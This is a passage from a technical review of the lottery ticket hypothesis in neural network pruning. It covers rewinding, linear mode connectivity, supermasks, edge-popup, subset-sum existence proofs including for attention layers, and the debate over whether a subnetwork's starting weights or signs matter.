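Rewinding explains where suitable weights come from, but random masks fail on those same weights, so the choice of mask must also matter. Because the procedure builds the mask from weights at the end of training, the mask may carry information about the trained network back to step k. In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2022), Paul, Chen and colleagues tried to identify that information.

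Their answer treats every possible setting of a network's weights as a point in space. For a network with three weights, the space is three-dimensional, and a mask that removes the third weight confines the network to the plane where the third coordinate is zero. A trained network lies in a region of equally good settings, each connected to it by a straight line along which error stays low. A useful mask picks out a plane, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, that passes through this region. Deleting the smallest weights is a natural way to look for such a plane, because it moves the trained network the shortest distance for a given number of deletions. The network is still inside the region after light pruning. Heavier pruning moves it outside, but rewinding and retraining within the plane bring it back.

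Paul and colleagues tested this by measuring the error along the line between the weights of trained networks from successive pruning rounds. With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, rewinding to step 0 or step 250 produced subnetworks that neither matched the full network's accuracy nor connected to the previous round's solution. Rewinding to step 2,000 produced subnetworks that did both. The pattern was the same for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where rewinding failed at steps 0 and 1,250 and succeeded at step 5,000. Step 5,000 was nearly a third of the way through an unusually short run of 15,970 steps, so "early" is a loose description here. As sparsity increased, successive rounds stopped being connected at the same level where the subnetworks stopped matching the full network.

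Each successive solution is connected to the next, but not necessarily to all the others. On ImageNet, Paul and colleagues found a barrier between the earliest and the last matching solutions. The first two solutions may also be unconnected, because the full network is not yet stable at the rewinding step. Subnetworks with 80% of the weights match anyway, probably because they still have many good solutions.

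A mask that points to a good region is useful only if training reaches that region. Applying a new mask to θₖ perturbs it by deleting some of its weights. Paul and colleagues replaced this perturbation with a random one of the same size. Wherever pruning had produced a matching subnetwork, the randomly perturbed network also trained back into the region of the previous solution. So from a late enough rewinding step, SGD is robust to weight perturbations of this size as well as to changes in data order, which lets it return to the region after pruning.

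The same picture explains why pruning has to be gradual. Let D be the number of weights left before a round, R the distance that pruning moves the trained network, and rᵢ the distance the network can move in direction i before its error rises beyond an allowed amount. The rᵢ are large in flat directions and small in steep ones. If the region is a simple bowl and the mask behaves like a random choice of subspace, retraining should succeed when the fraction f of weights removed satisfies

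f < (1/D) × the sum over i of rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²).

Suppose every rᵢ equals r. If pruning moves the network by r, the limit is 1/(1 + 1), or 50% of the weights. If it moves the network by 2r, the limit falls to 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. Removing many weights at once raises both f and R, so it soon breaks the condition. The bowl also becomes steeper with each round, which lowers the limit further. The formula predicted well when random pruning would fail. Magnitude pruning could go slightly beyond the limit, because the smallest weights tend to lie in flatter directions. Paul and colleagues adjusted the fraction of weights pruned in each round to stay within the region. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, this let them prune ResNet-18 to the same sparsity in 7 rounds instead of 11.

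Retraining between rounds also serves to produce new small weights for the next round to remove. Rewinding does this, as does learning rate rewinding, which keeps the trained weights and repeats the whole learning-rate schedule. Fine-tuning for the same number of steps at a constant low rate leaves too few small weights, so further pruning moves the network too far.

### Revisions since 2025

Recent work mostly supports the idea that a mask carries information about the trained network, but changes the account of what else the subnetwork needs. Oh and colleagues started from a network that learning rate rewinding had pruned to about 9% of its weights on CIFAR-100. They replaced the size of every surviving weight with a random value, keeping only the signs and the trained values in the normalisation layers. The network still trained to a solution with a low barrier to the original one. When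 they reset the normalisation values too, the barrier was no longer low unless they had first used their own training method. This weakens the case for θₖ, because weights of random size can work if they have the right signs. But those signs come from the end of training, so the method takes more information from the trained network than using θₖ does.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a ticket as a sparse approximation of the trained network's top singular vectors, the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly. It also finds that straight-line interpolation between distant checkpoints improves performance mainly when the checkpoints share these vectors. This is consistent with the idea that the mask preserves the main structure of the solution and so helps training return to it.

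A toy model provides the clearest counterexample to an exact return. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, trained networks with one small hidden layer, usually of 16 or 32 neurons, to evaluate logical formulas, and could identify which neuron detects which part of a formula. In one run with 25% of the hidden layer's weights, the retrained subnetwork reached 96.3% accuracy, against 97.8% for the full network, but some of the detectors had moved to other neurons. Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a ticket consists of a mask and its initial values, and that it preserves a family of compatible features but not their exact places. Because this subnetwork was 1.5 points less accurate than the full network, the result may not contradict Paul and colleagues, who expect a connection only between matching solutions.

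### Whether stability causes success

At high sparsity, the subnetworks that are stable are also the ones that reach full accuracy, but in general a network can have either property without the other. A full ResNet-20, for example, is highly unstable at step 0 but reaches full accuracy by definition. Instability seems to lower accuracy only when a network has few excess weights, or when its mask comes from a solution that it doesn't reach again when retrained.

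Stability is not sufficient for effective training either. In *Finding Stable Subnetworks at Initialization with Dataset Distillation*, McDermott and Parhi (2025) ran iterative magnitude pruning on a synthetic dataset that condenses each class into 1 to 50 images, then trained the resulting subnetworks on the real data. In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and in ResNet-10 on ten ImageNet classes, these subnetworks were stable from step 0 even though the full networks were not. However, they trained to a higher loss than the unstable subnetworks that ordinary pruning found.

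Testing for a causal link requires changing stability directly, which Maene, Li and Moens (2021) did in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* by training on larger batches to reduce SGD noise. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and reset the weights to step 0 after every round. At the usual batch size of 128, the original weights were no better than new ones. At 1,024 and 2,048, training became stable and the original weights had a clear advantage. Both cases used the same kind of network and starting weights, so the failure at step 0 was due at least partly to the training method. It is uncertain whether this extends to large networks. Limited computing power kept the team to one small test on ResNet-50, in which they lowered the learning rate to a quarter of its original value. The accuracy gap between the subnetwork and the full network shrank only from 2.4 to 2.0 points,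 and the full network itself lost 4 points.

Maene and colleagues next kept training stable with large batches but added a penalty to the loss that pushed the weights away from every solution found in earlier rounds. The original weights lost their advantage and did about as well as new random ones, whose performance hardly changed. When the penalty applied only to the latest solution, the network returned to the one before it and could still produce winning tickets, though weaker ones. They then reversed the penalty in unstable training with small batches, so that it pulled the weights towards earlier solutions. This restored some of the winning tickets, though they did not perform as well as subnetworks found by rewinding.

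Stability probably makes a subnetwork accurate by allowing it to return to a solution like the one its mask came from. The penalty experiment is the stronger half of the evidence, but the pull towards earlier solutions also gives the subnetwork direct information about them. Its success therefore does not show that the mask and starting weights would have been enough. There is also some disagreement about how close the return must be. Maene and colleagues found straight-line connections between successive rounds only at medium sparsity, although the angles between solutions stayed small throughout compared with those from new random weights.

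A second intervention, by McDermott and Parhi, supports the same conclusion. They used the synthetic images to choose a stable mask with about 17% of the weights, then pruned further with ordinary iterative pruning on real data, always resetting to step 0. On subsets of ImageNet, this produced winning tickets with a tenth as many weights as ordinary pruning alone could reach, and at high sparsity they performed about as well as subnetworks rewound to epoch 3. At least in these smaller settings, an unstable network can contain a winning ticket at step 0 that the standard procedure misses.

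## The view that some subnetworks work without any training of their weights

If a mask carries information about a trained network, it may help even when the surviving weights are never trained. Zhou and colleagues tested this by applying masks from magnitude pruning to the original random weights and measuring accuracy before any training. On MNIST, where guessing gives about 10%, one such network classified nearly 40% of the digits correctly. They call a mask a supermask if it beats chance without training the weights. Researchers now use "strong lottery ticket" for a subnetwork of random weights that performs well untrained, and some argue that choosing which random weights to keep can replace training.

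### Supermasks

Zhou and colleagues explain the result by arguing that the mask repeats part of the training for the weights it removes. Suppose a weight starts at 0.30 and training shrinks it to 0.02. Magnitude pruning sets it to zero, which is close to its trained value. To test this explanation, they froze the pruned weights at their starting values instead of at zero and trained the rest. The networks did worse, except at some very high pruning levels. When they set a pruned weight to zero only if training had moved it towards zero, the networks did as well as with the usual method under light pruning and better under heavy pruning.

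This suggested a better rule for choosing supermasks, which was to keep weights that were large after training and had the same sign as before it. These masks reached about 80% accuracy on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10 without any weight training. Replacing each surviving weight with a constant of the same sign raised accuracy to 86% and 41%.

Zhou and colleagues then trained the mask directly. They gave each frozen weight a probability of being kept, drew a random mask from these probabilities at every step, and adjusted the probabilities by gradient descent. In a further variant, they made up for the missing connections by multiplying each layer's weights by the ratio of total weights to kept weights in that layer.

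| Network | Mask taken from a trained network | Learned mask | Learned mask with rescaling | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 (MNIST) | 79.3% | 95.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Conv-2 (CIFAR-10) | 22.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Conv-4 (CIFAR-10) | 23.7% | 65.4% | 71.7% | 75.4% |
| Conv-6 (CIFAR-10) | 24.0% | 65.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

The supermask figures slightly overstate accuracy, because each is the best test result across all pruning levels. With rescaled weights, the learned masks still came within about 4 percentage points of ordinary training on every network.

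### Edge-popup

Drawing a new random mask at every step makes the gradients noisy, since a large network will almost never use the same subnetwork twice. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, removed the randomness with an algorithm called edge-popup:

1. Draw random weights and freeze them. Give each weight a score, also random at first.
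2. For each batch of training examples, use only the k% of weights in each layer with the highest scores, and treat the rest as zero. Compute the network's output and the loss.
3. Adjust the score of every weight, including those not in use.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the whole of training, then keep the top k% as the final mask.

Step 3 needs a trick. A tiny change in a score usually leaves the top k% as they were, so the true gradient is almost always zero. Edge-popup instead uses a straight-through gradient, which ignores the cut-off and treats each connection's contribution as if it grew in proportion to its score. For a connection with weight w from neuron u to neuron v, the update to the score s is

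s ← s − α × (∂L/∂I) × w × Z.

Here α is the learning rate, Z is the output of u, I is the sum arriving at v, and ∂L/∂I is the rate at which the loss L changes with that sum. If a larger sum would lower the loss, scores rise for connections that increase the sum and fall for those that decrease it.

Take neuron A from the first section's example, with its starting weights and the input (1, 2, 1). Suppose that two of its three weights are in use, α is 0.1, and the loss falls by 1 for each unit that A's sum rises.

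| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, w (never changes) | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| Contribution to the sum, w × Z | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0.10 |
| Score before the update | 0.50 (in use) | 0.45 (in use) | 0.40 |
| Score after the update | 0.52 (in use) | 0.37 | 0.41 (in use) |

The third weight replaces the second, and A's sum rises from −0.60 to 0.30. Ramanujan and colleagues prove that a swap like this lowers the loss on the current batch if the loss is smooth and the change in the sum is small. The proof does not cover the whole run, so edge-popup could still end with a poor mask.

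On CIFAR-10, edge-popup did best with 30% to 70% of the weights remaining, far more than the winning tickets of earlier sections keep. Ramanujan and colleagues suggest this is because there are more masks to choose from near 50%. With ten weights, for example, 252 masks keep five of them but only ten keep one. Wider networks also helped, even with the same number of weights kept. In a wide enough Conv-6, a subnetwork with half the random weights was as accurate as the full network was after normal training.

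Their best-known result is on ImageNet. The table gives accuracies for edge-popup with 30% of the weights remaining. "Signed constants" means all weights in a layer have the same size and only their signs are random.

| Network | Edge-popup, normally distributed weights | Edge-popup, signed constants | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 61.7% | 68.6% | 76.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 68.0% | 73.3% | 78.1% |

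The Wide ResNet-50 subnetwork has 20.6 million weights and scores 73.3%, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million. Only the mask was learned, and even the normalisation layers stayed at their default settings. The result depends on using signed constants as weights, since ordinary random weights score 5 points lower. The subnetwork is therefore as good as a trained network of about its own size, as Ramanujan and colleagues had conjectured. But it scores 4.8 points lower than the full Wide ResNet-50 does when trained, whereas a winning ticket must match the full network.

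A mask either keeps a connection's random value or sets it to zero. *Slot Machines* (2021) describes a method that instead selects one of K fixed random values for each connection. LeNet-300-100 reached 97.0% accuracy on MNIST with K = 2 and 98.2% with K = 8. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer convolutional network with K = 8 was more accurate than the same network trained in the usual way. Having enough random values to choose from may therefore matter more than removing connections.

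### The first existence proof

Ramanujan and colleagues also gave an informal reason to expect good subnetworks. If each subnetwork has a tiny chance q of being good enough and there are S subnetworks, the chance that all of them fail is roughly (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as the network grows. This argument treats overlapping subnetworks as independent and does not establish how large the network must be.

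In *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), Malach, Yehudai and colleagues gave the first proof that such subnetworks exist. They show how to prune a random network with 2l layers so that it imitates a target network, which can be any network with l layers whose weights are not too large. The networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

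The proof replaces each weight w in the target with a path through two random layers. An input x passes through a first random weight, a hidden neuron and a second random weight, so the path multiplies x by the product of the two weights. If that product is close to w, the path approximates w. Because of the ReLU, one path works only for positive x, and negative x needs a second path. For a neuron with d inputs and a total error of at most ε, the chance that a random pair of paths fits is proportional to ε/d. With many more than d/ε hidden neurons, a suitable pair almost certainly exists for every weight, and the mask deletes everything else. The pruned network has about twice as many weights as the target.

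But the random network has to be enormous. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) estimates that this proof requires a width of about d⁵l²/ε², ignoring constants and logarithms, to match a target network of width d and depth l to within an error of ε. For a two-layer target with 100 neurons per layer and an error of 0.01, that is 4 × 10¹⁴ neurons per layer. The proof could not explain why edge-popup worked, because edge-popup had succeeded in networks only a few times larger than the trained ones they matched.

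Malach and colleagues also found that deleting whole neurons from a random two-layer network is about as powerful as leaving the first layer random and training only the second. Networks trained that way can need exponentially many neurons, or exponentially large weights, to approximate even a single ReLU neuron. The case for strong lottery tickets therefore depends on unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights.

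### Adding up random weights

Malach and colleagues' proof approximates each target weight with one random value. Pensia and colleagues instead use the sum of several random values. Choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total is called the subset-sum problem.

Suppose the target weight is 0.437 and the ten random values are

0.613, −0.352, 0.808, −0.927, 0.174, −0.581, 0.296, 0.945, −0.118 and −0.764.

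The closest single value is 0.296, which is off by 0.141. Adding 0.808 and −0.352 gives 0.456, off by 0.019. Adding 0.613, 0.808, −0.927, 0.296 and −0.352 gives 0.438, off by 0.001. Such close matches are normal because there are many sums to choose from in a narrow range. Each of the ten values can be included or left out, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sums, most of them within a few units of zero.

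Each extra value doubles the number of sums but spreads them out only slightly, so the typical error nearly halves. The table gives rough estimates for values drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and a target weight near zero.

| Random values | Possible sums | Typical error, best single value | Typical error, best sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.07 | 0.00005 |
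| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.05 | 0.000002 |

Getting within ε of a target takes about 1/ε random values if only one of them can be used, but only a number proportional to log(1/ε) if they can be added together. George Lueker proved in 1998 that, for some constant C, if n is at least C log(2/ε), then with probability at least 1 − ε, every target between −0.5 and 0.5 is within ε of the sum of some subset of the n values.

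Pensia and colleagues adapted this theorem to ReLU networks. Their random network still has 2l layers, but its width only has to be about d log(dl/ε), times a constant. For the two-layer target above, this is about 1,000 neurons per layer before multiplying by the constant, instead of 4 × 10¹⁴. With high probability, a single random network of this size can be pruned to approximate every target of the given shape.

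They also proved that no method can do much better when the random network has two layers. A network with N weights has at most 2^N masks, so choosing a mask can specify at most N bits. Specifying the d² weights of a target layer to within ε takes about d² log₂(1/ε) bits, so N must be at least about that large.

As a test, Pensia and colleagues rebuilt a trained MNIST network with 397,000 weights, allowing about 21 random values for each weight and an error of 0.01. The copy matched the original's accuracy of 97.19% and used 3.7 million random values, or about nine for each original weight. Finding those values took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. A subnetwork built this way is a small part of the random network but much larger than the network it reproduces.

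### Low-precision weights and attention layers

Computers store weights with limited precision, so a sum can match its target exactly. Kumar and Natale (2025), in *Quantization vs Pruning*, used the known result that, given more than about log₂ M random whole numbers between −M and M, some subset almost certainly adds up exactly to a given target that is not too large. For M = 1,000,000, that is about 20 numbers. They proved that a random network with about d log(1/δ) neurons per layer, where δ is the gap between neighbouring weight values, can be pruned to reproduce a low-precision target exactly, and that this width is the smallest possible up to a constant factor. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets*, covered exact and approximate copies in one theorem. They also showed that the chance of failure falls exponentially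 as the random network gets wider, much faster than the earlier proof had guaranteed.

Extending the earlier proofs to transformers, the networks behind modern language models, required a new argument. A transformer's attention layers compute how much each word fragment should draw on each of the others. They multiply one fragment's vector by a "query" matrix and the other's by a "key" matrix, then combine the results into a single number. Pruning one random matrix cannot approximate an arbitrary matrix, because each entry can only keep its random value or become zero. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, noticed that only the product of the query and key matrices affects the result. Two random matrices can be pruned to approximate that product through subset sums, just as two random layers approximate one layer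 in the earlier proofs. The same method applies to the two matrices that produce the layer's output, so the random network needs wider attention layers but no extra ones.

The required width is again about d times a logarithm. The proof extends to whole transformers without normalisation layers, but practical transformers have these layers. In small synthetic tests, the error was close to 0.8 × e^(−0.06n), where n is the hidden width, so it halved with roughly every 12 units of added width.

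The proof by Otsuka and colleagues uses query and key weights multiplied by the fourth root of the hidden width, or about 2.8 in GPT-2, an early language model. When they applied this scaling to random GPT-2 networks and ran edge-popup, the resulting subnetworks predicted Wikipedia text better than those found without it and came closer to the performance of trained models. Scaling the weights up further made the results worse.

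### Newer ways to find the mask

These proofs do not provide a practical way to find a mask without a trained network to copy. Two methods from 2026 are meant to improve on edge-popup.

Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, avoid the straight-through gradient. They multiply each frozen weight by a gate

z = max(0, min(1, μ + noise)),

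where μ is a learned number and the noise is drawn afresh during training from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5. A gate can take any value between 0 and 1, so gradient descent can adjust μ directly. A penalty on the probability that each gate is open pushes the network to use fewer weights. At μ = 0.5, where every gate starts, that probability is 84%, and at μ = −0.5 it is 16%. After training, they drop the noise and keep the weights whose μ is above zero.

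| Network | Task | Weights remaining | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | MNIST | 55% | 96% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 83.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 9.5% | 88% |
| ViT-base (vision transformer) | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 76% |
| Swin-T (vision transformer) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 80% |

Tsayag and Lindenbaum report that edge-popup needs 50% of the weights to reach the same 88% with Wide ResNet-50. If so, their method finds much sparser subnetworks than edge-popup does, but their accuracy is still low for networks of this size. A fully trained Swin-T scores 87.3%. The Wide ResNet-50 subnetwork keeps more than six million weights and is less accurate than a trained ResNet-20, which has 274,000 weights and scores 91.7%. The MNIST result is no real advance, since Zhou and colleagues' learned masks had already reached 95.3% on the same network, and 97.8% with rescaling.

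Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Scoring*, address a different weakness of edge-popup, which is that someone has to choose how many weights it keeps in each layer. They tested a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of clothing pictures in ten classes. Edge-popup's accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 84.4% depending on these choices, although the best results came from keeping many more weights. Trying every combination of choices is impractical, since even a three-layer network with 950 weights has more than 18 million of them.

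The new method adds a dummy score for every real one. Real and dummy entries compete for a fixed number of places, and a dummy that takes a place contributes nothing, so the share of real weights in each layer can change during training. The method reached 82.7% accuracy while keeping 18.7% of the weights, compared with 77.7% for edge-popup, which kept 10%. In a separate run where both kept 10%, the new method reached 78.0% and edge-popup 77.7%. The main benefit is probably that it removes the search for how many weights to keep in each layer, rather than finding better masks of a given size.

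### Whether choosing a mask counts as training

The existence proofs are sound, but they explain little about how a network learns. Each proof starts with a target network whose weights are already good and shows that some mask can copy it. Kumar and colleagues call the target "merely a proof artifact" that nobody knows in practice. Pensia and colleagues had to train their MNIST network before they could rebuild it from random values.

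The theorems imply that a wide enough random network contains an accurate image classifier, but also classifiers that give wrong answers. Only the mask, which is chosen using the training data, singles out the accurate one. In Frankle and Carbin's view, by contrast, a subnetwork trains well because it happened to start with favourable weights.

Finding the mask is a form of training. On ImageNet, edge-popup ran for 100 epochs of gradient descent on labelled pictures, about as long as normal training. For Wide ResNet-50, it made 69 million yes-or-no choices about which weights to keep instead of setting 69 million weight values. Supporters of the view largely accept that this is training. Malach and colleagues conclude that pruning a random network is as powerful as optimising its weights, which makes pruning an alternative way to train the network. Pruning a random network also saves storage,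 because the mask and the random number generator's seed are enough to recreate the network. The mask for Wide ResNet-50 takes up about 9 megabytes, compared with about 87 for the trained ResNet-34 at the usual 32 bits per weight.

It is also uncertain how often gradient descent finds a good mask when one exists. Malach and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find the best subnetwork for every task. This is a weak objection, because they derived it from the same result for ordinary training, which usually works anyway. Experiments are more informative, and they show that edge-popup and its successors do find good masks. On harder tasks, however, these masks perform several points below normal training, and the outcome depends heavily on the distribution of the random weights and the number kept in each layer.

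By Frankle and Carbin's definition, a sparse subnetwork that matched the full network's accuracy before any training would be a winning ticket. However, the theorems guarantee only the accuracy of the smaller target, and the ImageNet subnetworks did not match their full networks. Christopherson and colleagues tested whether subnetworks that are accurate before training also train better than others. With a requested 10% of the weights remaining, their own subnetworks scored 82.5% before any weight training and 83.4% after it. Two older methods, SNIP and GraSP, choose a mask from a quick calculation on the untrained network. Their subnetworks started near chance accuracy but exceeded 83% after training. On this task, initial accuracy gave a subnetwork almost no advantage once its weights were trained.

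## The view that the starting weights are not special

A subnetwork with near-chance accuracy before training can end up as accurate as one that already performed well. Sceptics go further and argue that a subnetwork needs no particular starting weights to train well. Their evidence is strongest for pruning that removes whole channels. When pruning removes single weights, networks given new starting weights often do worse, and researchers disagree about why.

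### Fresh weights after structured pruning

Liu and colleagues tested six published methods that remove filters, channels or blocks of layers, and one that removes single weights. For each pruned network, they compared keeping the trained weights with training the same architecture from fresh random ones. A small network needs less computation per epoch, so they trained the fresh networks in two ways: for as many epochs as the large network, and for about as much computation. (On ImageNet, they never more than doubled the epochs.)

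| What pruning removed | Network and task | Full network | Trained weights kept | Fresh weights, same epochs | Fresh weights, more epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | ResNet-34, ImageNet | 73.31% | 72.56% | 72.77% | 73.03% |
| Half the channels | VGG-11, ImageNet | 70.84% | 68.62% | 70.00% | 71.18% |
| Blocks of layers | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.12% | 71.82% | 72.55% | 73.41% |
| Single weights (40% remaining) | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.15% | 76.09% | 73.69% | 74.91% |
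| Single weights (5% remaining) | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 95.24% | 94.19% | 92.91% | 93.44% |

The first three rows are typical of structured pruning. With the longer training, fresh weights matched or beat the trained ones in nearly every structured-pruning test. A person who decides in advance how many channels each layer keeps doesn't need to train the large network.

Liu and colleagues think that pruning algorithms that choose the architecture themselves are useful because they find how many channels each layer needs. On VGG networks, the architectures found this way needed only a fifth as many weights as uniformly pruned ones to reach the same accuracy. On ResNets and DenseNets, the algorithm often had no such advantage because it pruned every part of the network by a similar proportion.

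But structured pruning is a weak test of the lottery ticket hypothesis, because it leaves a narrower or shallower dense network, which usually trains well from random weights. The two-neuron XOR networks were an exception, probably because they had no neurons to spare. The result may also depend on the pruning method. According to *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020), several newer methods that adapt the weights and the mask to each other during training beat retraining from random weights.

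### Learning rate and scale

Liu and colleagues also tested winning tickets directly. They pruned individual weights from two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10, kept the mask, and trained the remaining weights from either their original starting values or new ones. The unpruned VGG-16 and ResNet-50 scored 93.76% and 93.48% at a learning rate of 0.1, and 92.69% and 91.06% at 0.01.

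| Network | Weights remaining | Rate 0.1, original weights | Rate 0.1, new weights | Rate 0.01, original weights | Rate 0.01, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 20% | 93.74% | 93.72% | 92.75% | 92.07% |
| VGG-16 | 5% | 93.18% | 93.05% | 92.58% | 91.83% |
| ResNet-50 | 20% | 91.83% | 91.69% | 90.92% | 89.71% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 88.75% | 88.59% | 87.76% | 87.20% |

The original weights gave a clear benefit only at the lower rate. Even then, they did worse in every row than new weights at the higher rate, so anyone who wants an accurate network would choose the higher rate and could ignore the starting weights. Iterative pruning gave the same pattern. When the team removed whole filters, the original weights made no difference at either rate.

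This mostly resolves the conflict with Frankle and Carbin, who did most of their work on small networks at low learning rates. It does not show that new weights are good enough, because at the higher rate, ResNet-50 with 20% of its weights fell more than 1.5 points short of the full network with either set of starting weights. VGG-16 with 20% of its weights did match its full network, but that is a trivial sparsity for VGG-16.

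Gale and colleagues tested three to five masks at each pruning level on the larger tasks of ImageNet and translation. Networks trained from either the original starting weights or fresh ones did not match networks pruned during training. Gale and colleagues suspect that fresh weights had worked for Liu and colleagues only because the pruning was light and the tasks fairly small. Both groups therefore agree that the original weights have no special value, but for different reasons. Almost any random weights work after channel pruning, whereas neither original nor fresh weights work after heavy unstructured pruning on large tasks.

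Gale and colleagues took each mask from a single training run with gradual pruning, then reset the weights to step 0. Frankle and colleagues later found that resetting to step 0 also failed in their experiments, but that rewinding to a slightly later step worked. The large-scale results are therefore evidence against the idea that trainable subnetworks depend on lucky initial weights, but not against the idea that such subnetworks form early in training.

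### Tickets that relearn an old solution

Even where tickets work, their starting weights may not be the reason. In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) compared tickets with the trained, pruned network that had supplied their mask. They tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet, keeping 20% of its weights and rewinding them to about the sixth epoch, and LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, keeping 5% of its weights and resetting them to step 0. In each case, they trained five networks from the ticket's weights and five from new random weights, all with the same mask.

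The ResNet-50 tickets finished about five times closer to the pruned network than the networks with new weights. Error stayed low along the straight line from each ticket's solution to the pruned network, but rose along the line from each network with new weights. The tickets also made similar predictions. The table shows the share of images on which networks disagreed with the pruned one, and the accuracy of five networks voting together. Voting improves accuracy most when the networks make different mistakes.

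| ResNet-50 networks | Average accuracy | Accuracy of five together | Disagreement with the pruned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 75.7% | 76.3% | 9.4% |
| Same mask, new weights | 71.2% | 74.1% | 20.3% |
| Separately pruned from different starts | 75.7% | 77.8% | 16.2% |

Combining five tickets added only about half a point, because all five had learned much the same thing. Their shared starting point does not explain this similarity. On LeNet-5, the predictions of five networks that started from the same new random weights differed from each other on 3.2% of digits, compared with only 0.4% for the tickets.

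These results weaken the idea of luck because they suggest that a ticket trains well as a result of how it was made. The full network first trained from the same starting weights to a good solution, and pruning then chose a mask that fits that solution. Resetting the weights puts the ticket back on a path whose end is known to be good. Almost any random start would look lucky after this treatment. The tickets still exist, and they still meet Frankle and Carbin's definition where they match the full network, but studying their starting weights may reveal little about how to choose good ones for a new problem.

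Evci and colleagues also tested more directly whether a ticket's starting weights were unusually easy to train. If they were, the loss should fall quickly at the start of training. They estimated the rate of this fall from the squared length of the gradient and found that it was low for tickets, much as it was for other sparse networks.

They did find that new weights can fail because they are poorly scaled, which is avoidable. Programmers usually scale random weights to the number of inputs a neuron has in the full network, so each neuron's signal is too weak after pruning. When they scaled the weights to the remaining inputs instead, the average accuracy of LeNet-5 with new weights rose from 63.0% to 97.7%, compared with 98.3% for the ticket. The change made no difference on ResNet-50, whose normalisation layers already correct the signal's size. Poor scaling can therefore explain some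 failures in small networks but not the gap on ImageNet.

The ResNet-50 tickets had already been trained for several epochs, so some likeness to the finished network was expected, but LeNet-5 behaved the same way from step 0. Paul and colleagues had reported connections only between successive rounds of pruning. Adnan and colleagues found an even closer link. Averaging two networks shrinks the internal signals, and after correcting for this, they found only a small barrier between the original full network and a subnetwork with 10% of its weights.

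### Signs learned by the full network

A middle position is that a subnetwork's starting weights need the right signs but not the right values. Zhou and colleagues found that small networks train well from new values as long as each weight keeps its original sign. Signs can't fully explain the results in large networks. Gadhikar and colleagues found that in ResNet-50 with 10% of its weights remaining, about half of those weights end training with the opposite sign to the one they started with, as would be expected if the starting signs were irrelevant.

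The signs of the weights at the end of training are far more useful. Gadhikar and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with masks from each of three methods. AC/DC alternates between training all the weights and training only some, RiGL regularly swaps weak connections for new ones, and STR gradually learns a cut-off for small weights.

| Starting weights | AC/DC mask | RiGL mask | STR mask |
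|---|---|---|---|
| None (original run, mask and weights trained together) | 74.7% | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| Signs from epoch 10, random sizes | 74.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Final signs, random sizes | 74.9% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| Final sizes, random signs | 70.9% | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| Random signs and sizes | 70.6% | 71.9% | 68.4% |

With the final signs, the sparse networks recovered the accuracy of the original runs. Without those signs, the learned masks helped little, since a completely random mask with random weights scored 71.6%.

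A network with one hidden neuron shows why the signs of weights can be hard to learn after pruning. Its output is a × max(0, w × x), and the target output is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so a = w = 1 is a solution. Suppose a starts at 0.5 and w at −0.5. The neuron responds only to negative inputs, for which the target is 0, so training shrinks both weights towards zero. Positive inputs leave the neuron switched off, so they never push w upwards.

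Extra inputs can let training correct the sign of w, even if only the first input matters to the task, because they sometimes switch the neuron on while the first input is positive. *Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding* (Gadhikar and Burkholz, 2024) uses this to explain why resetting weights can do harm. Training the full network turns w positive, and pruning removes the irrelevant inputs. Iterative magnitude pruning then resets w to its negative starting value, which the one-input network cannot correct. Learning rate rewinding keeps the trained weights, including the correct sign of w.

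Gadhikar and colleagues tried to correct signs without using the missing connections. Their method, Sign-In, replaces each weight with the product of two trainable numbers, which changes how fast the layers learn relative to each other. The table shows when each approach solves the one-neuron task. The results in the last column come from simulations, and the others come mainly from proofs.

| Starting signs | One input | Several inputs | One input with Sign-In | Several inputs with Sign-In |
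|---|---|---|---|---|
| a positive, w positive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| a positive, w negative | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| a negative, w positive | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| a negative, w negative | No | No | No | Yes |

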